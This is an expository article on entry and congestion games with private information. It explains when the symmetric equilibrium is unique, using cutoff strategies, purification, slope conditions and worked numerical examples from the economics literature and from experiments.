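# Entry and congestion games with private information: when the symmetric equilibrium is unique

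## Entry games: payoffs, equilibria and private information

In a market entry game, several players simultaneously and independently choose whether to enter a market or stay out, and the payoff from entering falls as more players enter. The market can be literal, as when firms decide whether to open a shop in a town, but it can also be a road that gets congested or a bar that is pleasant only when it is half empty. In each case, a player wants to enter when few others do. Some players therefore have to enter while others stay out, and when the players are identical, the rules don't determine which ones enter.

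Real players are rarely identical. A firm usually knows its own costs better than its rivals do, and it may have seen evidence about demand that they have not. This is called private information, and much of the theory of entry concerns how many equilibria remain when players have it. The game without private information is the natural starting point because finding its equilibria takes only a little algebra.

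### The linear entry game

In the simplest version payoffs fall along a straight line. The economists Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, give a player who stays out a fixed amount v. A player who enters earns

v + r(c − m),

where m is the number of entrants, himself included. The constant r is the amount that each further entrant costs everyone in the market. The constant c is the capacity, the number of entrants at which entering stops paying more than staying out. It lies between 1 and the number of players, N.

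Duffy and Hopkins set N = 6, v = $8, r = $2 and c = 2.1 in their experiment. A lone entrant then earns $10.20, two entrants earn $8.20 each, three earn $6.20 each, and all six earn $0.20 each if they all enter. Staying out always earns $8.

A player's decision depends on the gain from entering over staying out. If k others enter, that gain is r(c − 1 − k), which here is $2.20 when nobody else enters, $0.20 when one other does and −$1.80 when two do. Entry decisions are strategic substitutes, meaning that a player gains less from entering as more others enter. With strategic complements, the gain from an action rises as more others take it, as when a protest succeeds only if a crowd turns up. In their survey of the theory, *Strategic complementarity in games*, Vives and Vravosinos (2024) express the same distinction as "decreasing differences" and "increasing differences" in a player's own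 action and the actions of the others.

### Equilibria under complete information

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only his own. Suppose first that players use pure strategies, so that each either enters or stays out with certainty. No entrant gains by leaving if m ≤ c, and no player outside gains by entering if m + 1 ≥ c. A pure equilibrium therefore has at least c − 1 and at most c entrants, which means exactly 2 when c = 2.1. The two entrants earn $8.20 each and the four players who stay out earn $8 each, while a third entrant would get $6.20. Any two of the six players can be the entrants, so there are 15 pure equilibria.

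When the capacity c is a whole number, the game has a continuum of equilibria. With c = 2, for example, once one player has entered, a second is indifferent between entering and staying out, so he may enter with any probability. Duffy and Hopkins chose c = 2.1 to avoid this.

All the pure equilibria treat identical players differently. In a symmetric equilibrium everybody uses the same strategy, and in this game that strategy has to be mixed, meaning that each player enters with some probability p. A player who enters then expects (N − 1)p others beside him. He is indifferent when the expected total equals capacity:

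1 + (N − 1)p = c, so p = (c − 1)/(N − 1).

For the six players this is 1.1/5 = 0.22. This is the only solution because the expected gain from entering falls steadily as p rises, so it crosses zero only once. Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An Explanation of Anomalous Behavior in Models of Political Participation*, apply the same reasoning to a class of two-action games that includes voting and running for office. These games have one symmetric equilibrium if the expected gain from participating falls as others become more likely to participate, but may have several if it rises.

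Players coordinate badly in the symmetric equilibrium. An average of 1.32 players enter, but nobody enters 23% of the time, exactly two enter only 27% of the time, and three or more enter about one time in eight. Each player's expected payoff is $8, the same as he would get by never entering.

Asymmetric mixed equilibria lie between these extremes. In these, j players always enter, k players never do, and each of the rest enters with probability (c − 1 − j)/(N − j − k − 1), where j must be less than c − 1 and k less than N − c. The formula is the earlier indifference condition with j places taken and k players excluded. For example, if two of the six players never enter, the other four each enter with probability 1.1/3, or 0.367. If each assignment of players to roles is counted separately, the six-player game has 197 asymmetric mixed equilibria and 213 equilibria in all.

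| Equilibrium | What the six players do | Expected entrants | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Two always enter, four never do | 2 | $8.20 for entrants, $8.00 for the rest |
| Symmetric mixed | Each enters with probability 0.22 | 1.32 | $8.00 |
| Asymmetric mixed (one example) | Two never enter, four enter with probability 0.367 | 1.467 | $8.00 |

Expected entry lies between c − 1 and c in all 213 equilibria. Total entry in laboratory groups also tends to settle near capacity, so an observer can infer very little from the average alone about which equilibrium, if any, the group is playing.

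Theorists differ on whether to expect the symmetric equilibrium or an asymmetric one, but their positions are compatible. Goeree and Holt set the asymmetric equilibria aside as less plausible unless players have some way to coordinate. Duffy and Hopkins accept that the symmetric equilibrium may stand out when players meet once, but argue that people who play repeatedly learn to condition on what the others do and so move toward an asymmetric outcome. Six strangers have no way to agree on which two should enter, but they may find one by playing repeatedly.

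### Why a pure equilibrium always exists

The entry game is also a congestion game, a game in which players choose among resources and each resource is worth less the more players use it. The two resources here are the market and the outside option, which is a limiting case because it is worth v however many players choose it. Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that every congestion game has a pure equilibrium.

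His proof assigns each outcome a number, now known as the potential, which changes by exactly what a player gains or loses when he alone switches. Any switch that benefits the player therefore raises the potential. Since there are only finitely many outcomes, such switches must eventually stop, at an outcome where nobody can gain by switching alone. In the entry game, the potential with m entrants is r(c − 1) + r(c − 2) + … + r(c − m). With the numbers above, it is 0, 2.2, 2.4 and 0.6 for zero to three entrants and negative from four on, so the switching stops at two entrants, where the potential is highest.

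### Contributing can be a substitute too

Contributions to a public good can be substitutes, even though people often associate public goods with joint effort, which suggests complements. In the volunteer's dilemma, each of N people receives a benefit B if at least one of them volunteers, and each volunteer bears a cost C, smaller than B. Someone who expects another person to volunteer gains nothing by volunteering as well, so contributions are substitutes, and the pure equilibria are the N outcomes in which exactly one person volunteers.

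In the symmetric equilibrium, a volunteer gets B − C for certain. Someone who holds back gets B unless all the others hold back too, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(N−1). Setting the two payoffs equal gives p = 1 − (C/B)^(1/(N−1)). With B = 100 and C = 50, each person volunteers 50% of the time in a group of two but only 13% of the time in a group of six. The chance that nobody volunteers rises from 25% with two people to 44% with six, and it approaches 50% as the group grows. Real groups did better in Franzen's one-shot experiment, which Goeree and Holt reanalyse. In groups of 21 or more, the chance that nobody volunteered was practically zero.

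When a public good needs several contributors, one more contribution is wasted if too few others give or if enough already do. The incentive to contribute therefore depends on the pivot probability, the chance that a single contribution determines whether the good is provided.

### Types, signals and cutoffs

Suppose now that each player knows his own cost of entering and can only guess at everyone else's. This long blocked the theory, because a firm's best move depends on what it believes about its rival's costs, on what it believes the rival believes about its own costs, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, solved this problem by imagining a lottery that first fixes everyone's costs and information. Each player then sees only his own part of the result, but all players know the odds of the lottery. The beliefs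 about beliefs therefore follow from one probability distribution, and ordinary Nash equilibrium applies to the game that includes the lottery.

A player's type is what he privately knows about his own payoff. A strategy is now a rule that assigns an action to each of his possible types. In a Bayesian equilibrium, each player's rule is a best reply to the others' rules, given his beliefs about their types. The model assumes that types are drawn from a probability distribution on which all players agree. Actual firms may disagree about the probabilities, and Harsanyi treats that case separately.

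A private signal is information that only one player sees, about payoffs or about what others know. For example, a firm's own survey of demand tells it something about the market and, because rivals have probably surveyed the same market, something about what they have seen and will do. *Similarity of Information in Games* (2026) defines a symmetric equilibrium for games with such signals. All players use the same rule, under which they participate only at signals where the expected gain from participating is not negative and abstain only where it is not positive.

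Most applied work looks for a simple kind of rule called a cutoff strategy, in which a player takes the action only if his type or signal is on one side of a critical value. For example, each player in the six-player game could also have a private entry cost, drawn independently and uniformly from between $0 and $1. If every player enters when his cost is below t, each enters with probability t, and a player's expected gain from entering, before subtracting his cost, is 2(1.1 − 5t). A player whose cost is exactly t must be indifferent, so t = 2.2 − 10t, which gives t = $0.20. Each player therefore enters with probability 0.20, close to the 0.22 of the mixed equilibrium. No player randomises, though. They all follow the same rule and act differently because their costs differ.

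### Three questions about uniqueness

Papers on these games often announce that "the equilibrium is unique", and the phrase can answer any of three questions.

- Is the symmetric equilibrium unique? This compares only the equilibria in which all players use the same strategy.
- Is the equilibrium unique altogether? This also admits equilibria in which identical players use different strategies.
- Is the game dominance solvable? A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy does better whatever the opponents do. The game is dominance solvable if removing such strategies, over and over, leaves essentially one strategy profile.

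Under strategic complements, a symmetric game with only one symmetric equilibrium has no asymmetric equilibria. Vives and Vravosinos explain that the largest and smallest equilibria of such a game are symmetric, and that every strategy surviving repeated elimination of dominated strategies lies between them. If there is only one symmetric equilibrium, the largest and smallest equilibria are the same, so no other strategy survives.

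With strategic substitutes, a game can have a unique symmetric equilibrium without having a unique equilibrium or being solvable by eliminating dominated strategies. The six-player game without private costs has 213 equilibria, only one of them symmetric. Eliminating dominated strategies removes nothing from this game, because entering is best when nobody else enters and staying out is best when two others enter. Private costs can restore the stronger kinds of uniqueness, depending on how widely the costs vary.

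| Private costs spread evenly over | Symmetric cutoff | Asymmetric equilibria | Cutoffs that survive elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $1 | $0.20 | Yes | All |
| $0 to $4 | $0.63 | None | $0 to $2.20 |
| $0 to $12 | $1.20 | None | $1.20 only |

With costs up to $1, there is also an equilibrium in which one player always enters, another enters when his cost is below 20 cents, and four never enter. With costs up to $4, no such equilibrium exists. This follows from a condition that Vives and Vravosinos give for games in which only a player's own action and the total matter. The equilibrium is unique if each player's best reply falls as the others do more, but by less than one for one. Here one more expected entrant lowers a player's cutoff by $2, which is half of the $4 range, so his probability of entering falls by 0.5.

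Dominance solvability requires more, because a player who reasons by elimination has to allow for all five opponents changing their strategies at once. With costs up to $4, he can rule out entry by anyone with a cost above $2.20, because even a lone entrant gains no more than that. But each opponent might still enter with probability 0.55, which is enough to keep him out whatever his cost, so he can eliminate nothing further. Elimination leaves a single cutoff only when the range of costs is wider than $10.

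Published results need the same care. In a two-firm example in *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models* (2020), each firm enters when a private, normally distributed shock exceeds a threshold w, and a rival's presence changes its profit by δ < 0. Each firm is indifferent at its threshold, which gives one equation per firm. Setting the two thresholds equal reduces both equations to w + δ(1 − Φ(w)) = 0, where Φ(w) is the probability of a shock below w. The left side rises with w, so the symmetric threshold is unique. But when competition is strong enough, unequal thresholds also solve the pair of equations. At δ = −4, for example, one solution has thresholds of about 1.74 and 0.16.

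In *Search Contests* (2026), players compete for a prize by paying for random draws and submitting the first one above a threshold they choose. The symmetric equilibrium is unique for any number of players. With two players it is the only equilibrium, but with three or more there are also asymmetric equilibria in which some players are passive. The paper sets these aside as fragile because a passive player would raise her threshold if the active players occasionally submitted a draw below their own thresholds by mistake.

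## Independent private costs give one symmetric cutoff

When six players have private entry costs spread evenly between $0 and $1, the only symmetric equilibrium has a cutoff of $0.20. There is also exactly one symmetric cutoff for any other continuous distribution of costs, provided that the players draw their costs independently.

Suppose each of N players draws an entry cost from the same distribution and sees only his own. Let F(x) be the probability that a cost is at most x, and assume F is continuous, so no single cost has positive probability. Payoffs are the same as in the linear entry game, except that an entrant also pays his cost.

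### The proof

Whatever strategies the other players follow, a player who expects M of them to enter has an expected gain from entering of r(c − 1 − M), before subtracting his own cost. Because the costs are independent, he learns nothing about the others' costs from his own, so M is the same whether his cost is high or low. He should therefore enter if his cost is below r(c − 1 − M) and stay out if it is above.

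Every best reply is therefore a cutoff strategy, so every equilibrium, symmetric or asymmetric, consists of cutoff strategies. Mason and Valentinyi (2007) prove a version of this for a much wider class of games in *The Existence and Uniqueness of Monotone Pure Strategy Equilibrium in Bayesian Games*. They require only that the gain from a higher action rise with a player's type at some minimum rate, whatever the opponents do. In the entry game, the gain from entering rises by a dollar for every dollar that a player's cost falls.

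If all the players use the same cutoff x, each enters with probability F(x), and a player expects (N − 1)F(x) others in the market. A player whose cost is exactly x must be indifferent, since otherwise players with costs slightly above or below x would want to switch. The cutoff therefore solves

r(c − 1 − (N − 1)F(x)) = x.

Any solution is also an equilibrium, because the left side is a player's best cutoff when everyone else uses x.

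As x rises, the market gets more crowded, so the left side falls or stays level while the right side rises. The two sides can therefore be equal at most at one value of x. If costs are never negative and c is above 1, such a value exists, because the left side is r(c − 1), which is positive, at x = 0 and is no longer the larger side once x reaches r(c − 1). All of this holds even if the cost distribution has several peaks, or gaps where no costs occur.

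With costs spread evenly between $0 and $1, F(x) equals x and the equation gives the six-player cutoff of $0.20 again, so an average of 1.2 players enter. Averaged over all costs, a player now expects $8.02, slightly more than the $8 from staying out. Someone who can enter for free expects $8.20.

The six players could do much better by entering less often. If they all used a cutoff of about 10 cents, their combined expected gain over staying out would be 69 cents, compared with 12 cents in equilibrium. They enter too often because each player considers his own cost of entering but not the $2 by which his entry lowers every other entrant's payoff. Anderson and Engers, in *Participation Games*, find that players participate too much in the symmetric equilibrium whenever payoffs fall as the number of participants rises.

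The symmetric equilibrium can also be unique when firms choose when to enter. In *To Grab for the Market or to Bide One's Time*, Levin and Peck (2003) let firms with private entry costs move over several rounds. A firm that enters early is more likely to have the market to itself, but also more likely to enter at the same time as another firm. For general continuous cost distributions, Levin and Peck find a unique symmetric equilibrium in pure strategies. As the rounds get closer together, all the entry that matters happens within an arbitrarily short time.

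The proof does not rule out equilibria in which identical players use different cutoffs. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games* (2026) cites one condition that rules them out for two players: the highest density of the private costs, multiplied by the loss from a rival's entry, is below one.

### Shrinking the costs: purification

The cutoff equation also helps to explain the mixed equilibrium of the game without private costs. Let the costs range from $0 to $ε instead of from $0 to $1. A player with cutoff x enters with probability p = x/ε, so the equation becomes 2(1.1 − 5p) = εp, and

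p = 2.2/(10 + ε).

As ε shrinks to zero, p rises to 0.22, the entry probability in the symmetric mixed equilibrium.

| Costs spread evenly over | Cutoff | Entry probability | Expected entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $4 | $0.63 | 0.157 | 0.94 |
| $0 to $1 | $0.20 | 0.200 | 1.20 |
| $0 to $0.10 | $0.022 | 0.218 | 1.31 |
| $0 to $0.01 | $0.0022 | 0.2198 | 1.319 |
| No private costs | None | 0.22 | 1.32 |

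The last row has no cutoff because F is not continuous. Everyone has the same cost, so F jumps from 0 to 1 at that cost, and the left side of the equation drops from above the right side to below it without equalling it. The players then have to randomise in a symmetric equilibrium.

Mixed equilibria have long bothered game theorists. A player in one is indifferent between his actions, so he has no reason to enter with probability 0.22 rather than 0.5 or never. People also don't seem to choose by tossing weighted coins. Harsanyi's 1973 interpretation, now known as purification, avoids both difficulties. He argued that the payoffs in any model are approximations and that real players have small private reasons to prefer one action or the other. With private costs of up to one cent, for example, each player enters if his cost is below 0.22 cents. He almost always has a strict preference and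 never randomises, but his opponents can't see his cost, so they see him as entering about 22% of the time.

The result also holds when costs are not uniformly distributed. Suppose each player's cost is ε times a draw from some other continuous distribution. The right side of the equation is then ε times the draw at the cutoff, which goes to zero as ε does, so p approaches (c − 1)/(N − 1). Harsanyi proved more generally that in almost all finite games, every equilibrium is the limit of pure equilibria in games where players have small, independent private payoff shocks.

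The exceptions include games with a continuum of equilibria, such as the entry game with c = 2, where one player can always enter, a second can enter with any probability, and the rest stay out. Now add private costs spread evenly between −ε/2 and ε/2, where a negative cost means the player likes entering for its own sake. The second player enters exactly when his cost is negative, which is half the time however small ε is. No equilibrium of the game with private costs comes close to one in which he enters 30% of the time.

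Purification doesn't favour the symmetric equilibrium over the asymmetric ones, since the theorem covers both. The incentives can also be very weak. If costs are at most one cent, a player loses less than a cent by doing the opposite of what his cutoff prescribes, so people are unlikely to find the right cutoff by noticing their losses. Goeree and Holt instead attribute the randomness to noisy decision making, and recover the Nash equilibria as the noise disappears.

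### A fixed number of places

In the linear game one entrant too many reduces everyone's payoff by $2. In some markets the loss is larger. Suppose there are K places and each entrant earns a prize B if at most K players enter, but nothing if more do. Every entrant pays his private cost either way.

An entrant gets the prize if at most K − 1 of the other N − 1 players enter. When each of them enters with probability p, the number who do has a binomial distribution, and the probability that a place is free is

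Q(p) = Σ (N−1 choose k) p^k (1 − p)^(N−1−k), summed over k = 0, …, K − 1.

Here (N−1 choose k) is the number of ways to pick k entrants from the N − 1 others. The symmetric cutoff solves B·Q(F(x)) = x.

Q falls as p rises. If each opponent draws a random number between 0 and 1 and enters when it is below p, raising p can add entrants but never remove one, so a place is less likely to be free. The left side of the equation therefore falls or stays level as x rises, while the right side rises, so there is again only one solution. The same argument works for any payoff that falls with every extra entrant, whatever the shape of the decline.

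With six players and two places, Q(p) = (1 − p)^4 (1 + 4p). If the prize is $1 and costs are spread evenly between $0 and $1, the cutoff is about $0.38 and 2.26 players enter on average, which exceeds the number of places. More than two players enter 41% of the time, and then no entrant receives a prize.

Shrinking the costs has a much larger effect here than in the linear game. If costs only go up to 10 cents, each player enters with probability 0.63, and the market is overfull 86% of the time. In the limit everyone enters, because a player who pays nothing to enter loses nothing when the market is overfull. A common entry fee prevents this. If every entrant pays 50 cents and the private part of the cost shrinks to zero, the entry probability tends to about 0.31, the solution of Q(p) = 0.5.

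In *Tacit Coordination in a Decentralized Market Entry Game with Fixed Capacity*, Zwick and Rapoport (2002) ran an experiment in which they varied the entry fee for a market that could support only a fixed number of firms. Unlike in earlier experiments with linear payoffs, play did not converge to equilibrium, even in the aggregate. A group may therefore not reach the symmetric equilibrium even when it is unique.

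*Search Contests* gives another case where the payoff falls with each entrant. When the prize is too small to cover one draw by every player, the players randomise over whether to enter. Suppose three players compete for $100, each draw costs $40, and entrants know how many rivals they face. A lone entrant pays for one draw and makes $60. Two entrants together spend an average of $100 on draws, so each expects to make nothing. Three entrants draw once each and lose an average of $6.67 each. The only symmetric entry probability solves 60(1 − p)² = 6.67p², which gives p = 0.75. There are also three asymmetric equilibria in which two players always enter and the third stays out.

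### Where the proof breaks down

The proof relies on independent costs, identical players and a payoff that falls with every extra entrant. Without independence, the first step can fail because a player with a low cost might infer that his rivals also have low costs and expect many of them to enter. His best reply then need not be a cutoff.

If the players differ, best replies are still cutoffs, but a single equation no longer determines them all. In *Equilibrium uniqueness in entry games with private information*, Espín-Sánchez, Parra and Wang (2023) therefore give each firm a number called its strength. With two firms, a firm's strength is the cutoff at which it would be indifferent about entering if its rival used the same cutoff. Firms enter when their type is above the cutoff, so a lower number means a stronger firm. Identical firms have the same strength, which is their symmetric equilibrium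 cutoff.

When firms differ, strength only approximates the equilibrium cutoff. In a supplement to the paper, Espín-Sánchez and colleagues work out an auction in which a logger and a miller each see a signal of what the lot is worth to them before paying to take part. The stronger bidder has a strength of 3.47 and an equilibrium cutoff of 3.31, while the weaker bidder has a strength of 12.15 and a cutoff of 13.00. The strengths differ from the cutoffs because each strength is calculated as if the rival used the same cutoff. The stronger bidder's rival uses a much higher cutoff and so enters less often than that calculation assumes, which makes entry worthwhile at slightly lower signals. The weaker bidder needs a higher signal to enter because its rival uses a much lower cutoff and enters more often than assumed.

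The last requirement fails when an early entrant helps later ones. A new industry may need several firms before banks will lend to it or skilled people will work in it. Frankel (2024), in *Equilibrium Selection in Participation Games*, notes that activities that need a critical mass can have multiple equilibria. A small change to the six-player game produces them. The capacity rises to 4.1, and an entrant pays $8 if nobody else enters. Before his private cost, a player then loses $1.80 by entering alone but gains $4.20 if one other player enters. With two, three, four and five others, the gain is $2.20, $0.20, −$1.80 and −$3.80.

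Best replies are still cutoffs because the costs are independent. But the expected gain from entering rises and then falls as the others' entry probability increases, so it can equal the cutoff more than once. With costs spread evenly between $0 and $1, there are three symmetric equilibria.

| Symmetric equilibrium | Entry probability | Expected entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | 0 | 0 |
| Cutoff of about $0.08 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
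| Cutoff of about $0.55 | 0.55 | 3.30 |

The middle one is unstable. If the others raised their cutoffs slightly, each player would want to raise his own by more.

For games without private costs, *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (2013) gives a quick check that uses the list of gains from participating when nobody else does, when one other does, and so on. The number of symmetric equilibria in which players randomise is at most the number of times this list changes sign, provided the gains are not all zero. A list that always falls changes sign at most once, while the list with the $8 penalty changes sign twice. With private costs, a single sign change does not guarantee uniqueness, because a cost lowers every number in the list, and this can create more sign changes if the list rises anywhere.

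Seale and Olson (2001), in *Market Entry Decisions In An Experimental Game Setting*, tested a penalty of this kind on groups of 20 students, who had no private costs. The experimenters announced a capacity before each of 100 rounds. In one group, entrants paid a penalty unless at least five players entered. When the capacity was seven, an average of 1.9 players entered, although five entrants would all have made a profit. Three groups without the penalty averaged between 7.3 and 7.5 entrants at the same capacity. With a capacity of eight or more, the group with the penalty had at least five entrants in 68 of 70 rounds.

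In another group the threshold was ten. After the first ten rounds, nobody entered when the capacity was 10, 11 or 12, but an average of 13 players entered when it was 14. An empty market is an equilibrium at all of these capacities, so the theory alone does not determine the capacity at which a group will start entering. Each threshold was tested on only one group, and other groups might well have started entering at a different capacity.

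## When identical players use different cutoffs

When private costs are independent, only one symmetric equilibrium cutoff exists, but identical firms may also use different cutoffs in equilibrium. One firm enters at most of its possible costs because its rival rarely enters, and the rival rarely enters because the first firm usually does. Whether such equilibria exist depends on how strongly each firm reacts to the other.

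### A two-firm example

Suppose two firms each draw an entry cost, independently and uniformly, from between 0 and 1 (in millions of dollars, say). Before paying its entry cost, a firm makes 0.9 if it enters alone and 0.9 − δ if its rival enters too. A rival with cutoff y enters with probability y, so a firm's best cutoff is

x = 0.9 − δy,

or zero if that is negative.

With δ = 0.5, the only equilibrium is a cutoff of 0.6 for both firms. If firm 1 raised its cutoff to 0.64, firm 2's best cutoff would fall to 0.58. Firm 1's best reply would then be 0.61, firm 2's would be 0.595, and the cutoffs would soon return to 0.6.

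With δ = 1.5, the symmetric cutoff is 0.36, but a small deviation from it now grows. If firm 1 raises its cutoff to 0.40, firm 2's best cutoff falls to 0.30. The next best replies, alternating between the firms and starting with firm 1, are 0.45, 0.225, 0.56, 0.06 and 0.82. Firm 2 then stops entering altogether, and firm 1 settles at 0.9. The pair (0.9, 0) is an equilibrium because firm 2 would expect to lose 0.45 by entering even if its entry cost were zero. By symmetry, (0, 0.9) is also an equilibrium.

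| Loss δ | Cutoffs | Both enter | Neither enters | Expected profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 36% | 16% | 0.18 and 0.18 |
| 1.5 | 0.36 and 0.36 | 13% | 41% | 0.065 and 0.065 |
| 1.5 | 0.9 and 0 | 0% | 10% | 0.405 and 0 |

In the asymmetric equilibrium with δ = 1.5, the firms together earn about three times as much as in the symmetric one, although one firm earns nothing.

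The change happens at δ = 1, where any two cutoffs that add up to 0.9 form an equilibrium. When its rival raises its cutoff, a firm lowers its own by a smaller amount if δ < 1 and by a larger amount if δ > 1.

### The slope condition

The same reasoning works for any continuous cost distribution F with density f, the rate at which F rises. If a firm earns π when it enters alone and δ less when its rival also enters, its best cutoff against a rival with cutoff y is π − δF(y). The slope of this best-reply curve is −δf(y).

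Suppose the two firms have cutoffs x₁ > x₂ in equilibrium. Then x₁ = π − δF(x₂) and x₂ = π − δF(x₁), and subtracting gives

x₁ − x₂ = δ[F(x₁) − F(x₂)].

The average density between the two cutoffs must therefore equal 1/δ exactly. If the density is below 1/δ everywhere, no asymmetric equilibrium exists. In other words, the best-reply curves must be flatter than slope one in absolute value. (For a firm that never enters, x₂ here stands for its expected profit from entering, which may be negative.)

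A partial converse also holds for two firms. If the curves are steeper than one at the symmetric cutoff, asymmetric equilibria must exist. When a firm starts with a cutoff slightly above the symmetric one, its reply to its rival's reply is higher still. That second reply can't exceed π, however high the starting cutoff, so for some starting cutoff between the symmetric one and π, the second reply must equal the starting cutoff.

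Spreading the costs over a wider range lowers their density. With δ = 1.5, spreading them evenly over 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1 gives a slope of 0.75, and in the only equilibrium both firms use a cutoff of about 0.51.

A large variance isn't enough, though. Suppose half of all costs are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.4 and the other half exceed 10. The variance is large, but the density between 0.3 and 0.4 is 5, so the slope there is 7.5. One firm can then enter whenever its cost is below 0.9, which happens half the time, while the other never enters.

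Adding players does not make the condition stricter in the linear entry game. Any two players face the same other opponents, whose effect cancels when one cutoff equation is subtracted from the other, leaving the equation above. The condition for dominance solvability is stricter because it multiplies the slope by the number of opponents. Mason and Valentinyi use a related argument to prove uniqueness in more general games. *Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium* (2025) describes this argument as a contraction, in which best replies bring any two sets of strategies closer together, so two different sets can't both be equilibria.

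### Firms of different strength

Real firms usually differ, so there is no symmetric equilibrium to select. Applied economists have often dealt with this by assuming an order of entry, for example that the most profitable firm moves first. Espín-Sánchez and colleagues instead rank firms by strength, calculated as if the rival used the same cutoff. They call an equilibrium herculean if stronger firms enter at less favourable types than weaker ones.

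In the two-firm example, suppose firm A still earns 0.9 when it enters alone, but firm B earns only 0.7. A firm's strength s solves s = π − δs. Firms enter when their costs are low, so a higher s means a stronger firm.

| Loss δ | Strengths of A and B | Equilibrium cutoffs of A and B | Herculean? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 and 0.47 | 0.73 and 0.33 | Yes |
| 1.5 | 0.36 and 0.28 | 0.90 and 0 | Yes |
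| 1.5 | 0.36 and 0.28 | 0.12 and 0.52 | No |
| 1.5 | 0.36 and 0.28 | 0 and 0.70 | No |

With two firms, a herculean equilibrium always exists, however steep the best replies are. To see why in this example, let A use its own strength as its cutoff. That is higher than B's strength, so B's best reply is at or below B's strength. B then enters less often than we assumed when calculating A's strength, so A's best reply is at least as high as A's strength. But A's cutoff can never exceed its profit from entering alone. So there must be a cutoff for A between its strength and that profit at which the two firms' cutoffs are best replies to each other, with B's at or below B's strength.

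*Entry Games under Private Information* (Espín-Sanchez and Parra, 2019) states this result for two firms without conditions. The abstract of the published version (2023) claims it for "environments of applied interest". The result is useful in practice when there are many firms, because n firms can be ordered by their cutoffs in n! ways, but computing n strengths identifies one order to look for.

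Espín-Sanchez and Parra also describe the herculean equilibrium as the counterpart of the symmetric equilibrium for unequal firms. That description fits when the slope of the best replies is below one in absolute value, but not when it is above one. With δ = 1.5, the herculean equilibrium stays at (0.9, 0) as B's profit from entering alone rises towards 0.9. The equilibrium that starts at (0.12, 0.52), in which the weaker firm enters more often, approaches the symmetric cutoffs of 0.36.

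Their condition for uniqueness allows a firm's profit to depend on its rival's type as well as on its entry. When the private information is only about entry costs, it reduces to

δ · f(v)/F(v) < 1

for every type v at which a firm might enter. Here a high type is good, so firms enter above their cutoffs. In their example, a firm with type v makes v alone and v − 4 if its rival enters, and types are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. Earlier work by Berry and Tamer had noted the extremes: several equilibria when σ is zero and only one when it is infinite. A firm never enters with a type below zero, and f/F falls as v rises, so the condition only needs checking at v = 0. It holds when σ exceeds 3.876.

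The slope condition gives a much lower number. A normal density never exceeds 1/(σ√(2π)), so the equilibrium is unique if 4/(σ√(2π)) < 1, which holds when σ is above about 1.6. In a 2021 supplement, Espín-Sánchez and colleagues use a less demanding condition that multiplies the left side by the probability that the rival's type is below its cutoff. In the same example, with that probability at its highest possible value, this condition requires σ above about 3.3.

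| Condition | Guarantees a unique equilibrium when |
|---|---|
| Espín-Sanchez and Parra, 2019 slides | σ > 3.876 |
| Espín-Sánchez and colleagues, 2021 supplement | σ > 3.3 |
| Slope below one everywhere | σ > 1.6 |
| Slope below one at the symmetric cutoff | σ > 1.51 |

The last row is the exact boundary in this example. For a normal distribution, asymmetric equilibria exist only if the slope at the symmetric cutoff exceeds one. At σ = 1, for instance, the game has a symmetric equilibrium with a cutoff of 1.39 and an asymmetric one with cutoffs of about 0.04 and 3.33, in which the firms enter 83% and 1% of the time, respectively.

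The published conditions are stricter than the slope condition because they bound each firm's reaction separately, after dividing by a probability. With two firms, the equilibrium is unique if the product of the slopes of their best-reply curves is less than one. Multiplying the two firms' inequalities in the 2021 condition cancels the probabilities and leaves exactly this product. The 2021 condition is still useful when payoffs are more complicated, as in the timber auction with a logger and a miller. Espín-Sánchez and colleagues evaluate it there over the whole range of possible cutoffs and find that it always holds, so the equilibrium they compute is the only one.

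### Auctions with a participation cost

In some auctions, bidders must pay before they can bid, perhaps to inspect the goods or prepare an offer. *Equilibria in Second Price Auctions with Participation Costs* (Tan and Yilankaya 2003, published in 2006) studies a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The n bidders' values for the object are drawn independently from a distribution F on 0 to 1. Each bidder knows his own value and decides whether to pay a participation cost c. Anyone who takes part can do no better than bid his true value, so the only decision left is whether to participate.

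If everyone uses the cutoff a, a bidder whose value is exactly a wins only when nobody else participates. He then pays nothing for the object, so the symmetric cutoff solves

a·F(a)^(n−1) = c.

There is only one solution, because the left side rises with a. Whether asymmetric equilibria exist as well depends on the shape of F.

Take two bidders with cutoffs a < b < 1. The bidder with the lower cutoff is indifferent at value a, where he wins only if his rival stays out, so aF(b) = c. The other bidder, at value b, gets the whole b if his rival stays out and b − y if the rival participates with a value y between a and b. His expected gain works out as aF(a) plus the area under F between a and b, and this must also equal c. Since F is above F(a) throughout that interval, the area is larger than (b − a)F(a). The two conditions together therefore imply

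F(b)/b > F(a)/a.

If F is concave, meaning that higher values are never more common than lower ones, F(v)/v can't rise with v, so identical bidders can't use different cutoffs in equilibrium. Tan and Yilankaya prove this for any number of bidders, including cases where some bidders never participate. If F is strictly convex, meaning that higher values are more common, asymmetric equilibria exist at every participation cost. For any division of the bidders into two groups, there is an equilibrium in which the groups use different cutoffs.

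For example, suppose there are two bidders, with F(v) = v² and c = 0.125. The symmetric cutoff is 0.5, so each bidder participates 75% of the time. Another equilibrium has cutoffs of about 0.26 and 0.70, so one bidder participates 93% of the time and the other 51%.

The slope condition shows why the shape of the value distribution matters more than its spread here. At the symmetric cutoff a, the slope of a bidder's best reply is −a·f(a)/F(a). Doubling all values and the participation cost doesn't change this slope, because the marginal bidder loses the whole value of the object when a rival participates, so the loss doubles too. With F(v) = v², the slope is −2 whatever the participation cost.

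With other distributions, asymmetric equilibria may or may not exist. Tan and Yilankaya give the example F(v) = v³ − v² + v, which is concave for low values and convex for high ones. With two bidders, asymmetric equilibria exist only if the participation cost exceeds 0.1875. At that cost, the symmetric cutoff is 0.5 and the slope of the best-response function there is −1.

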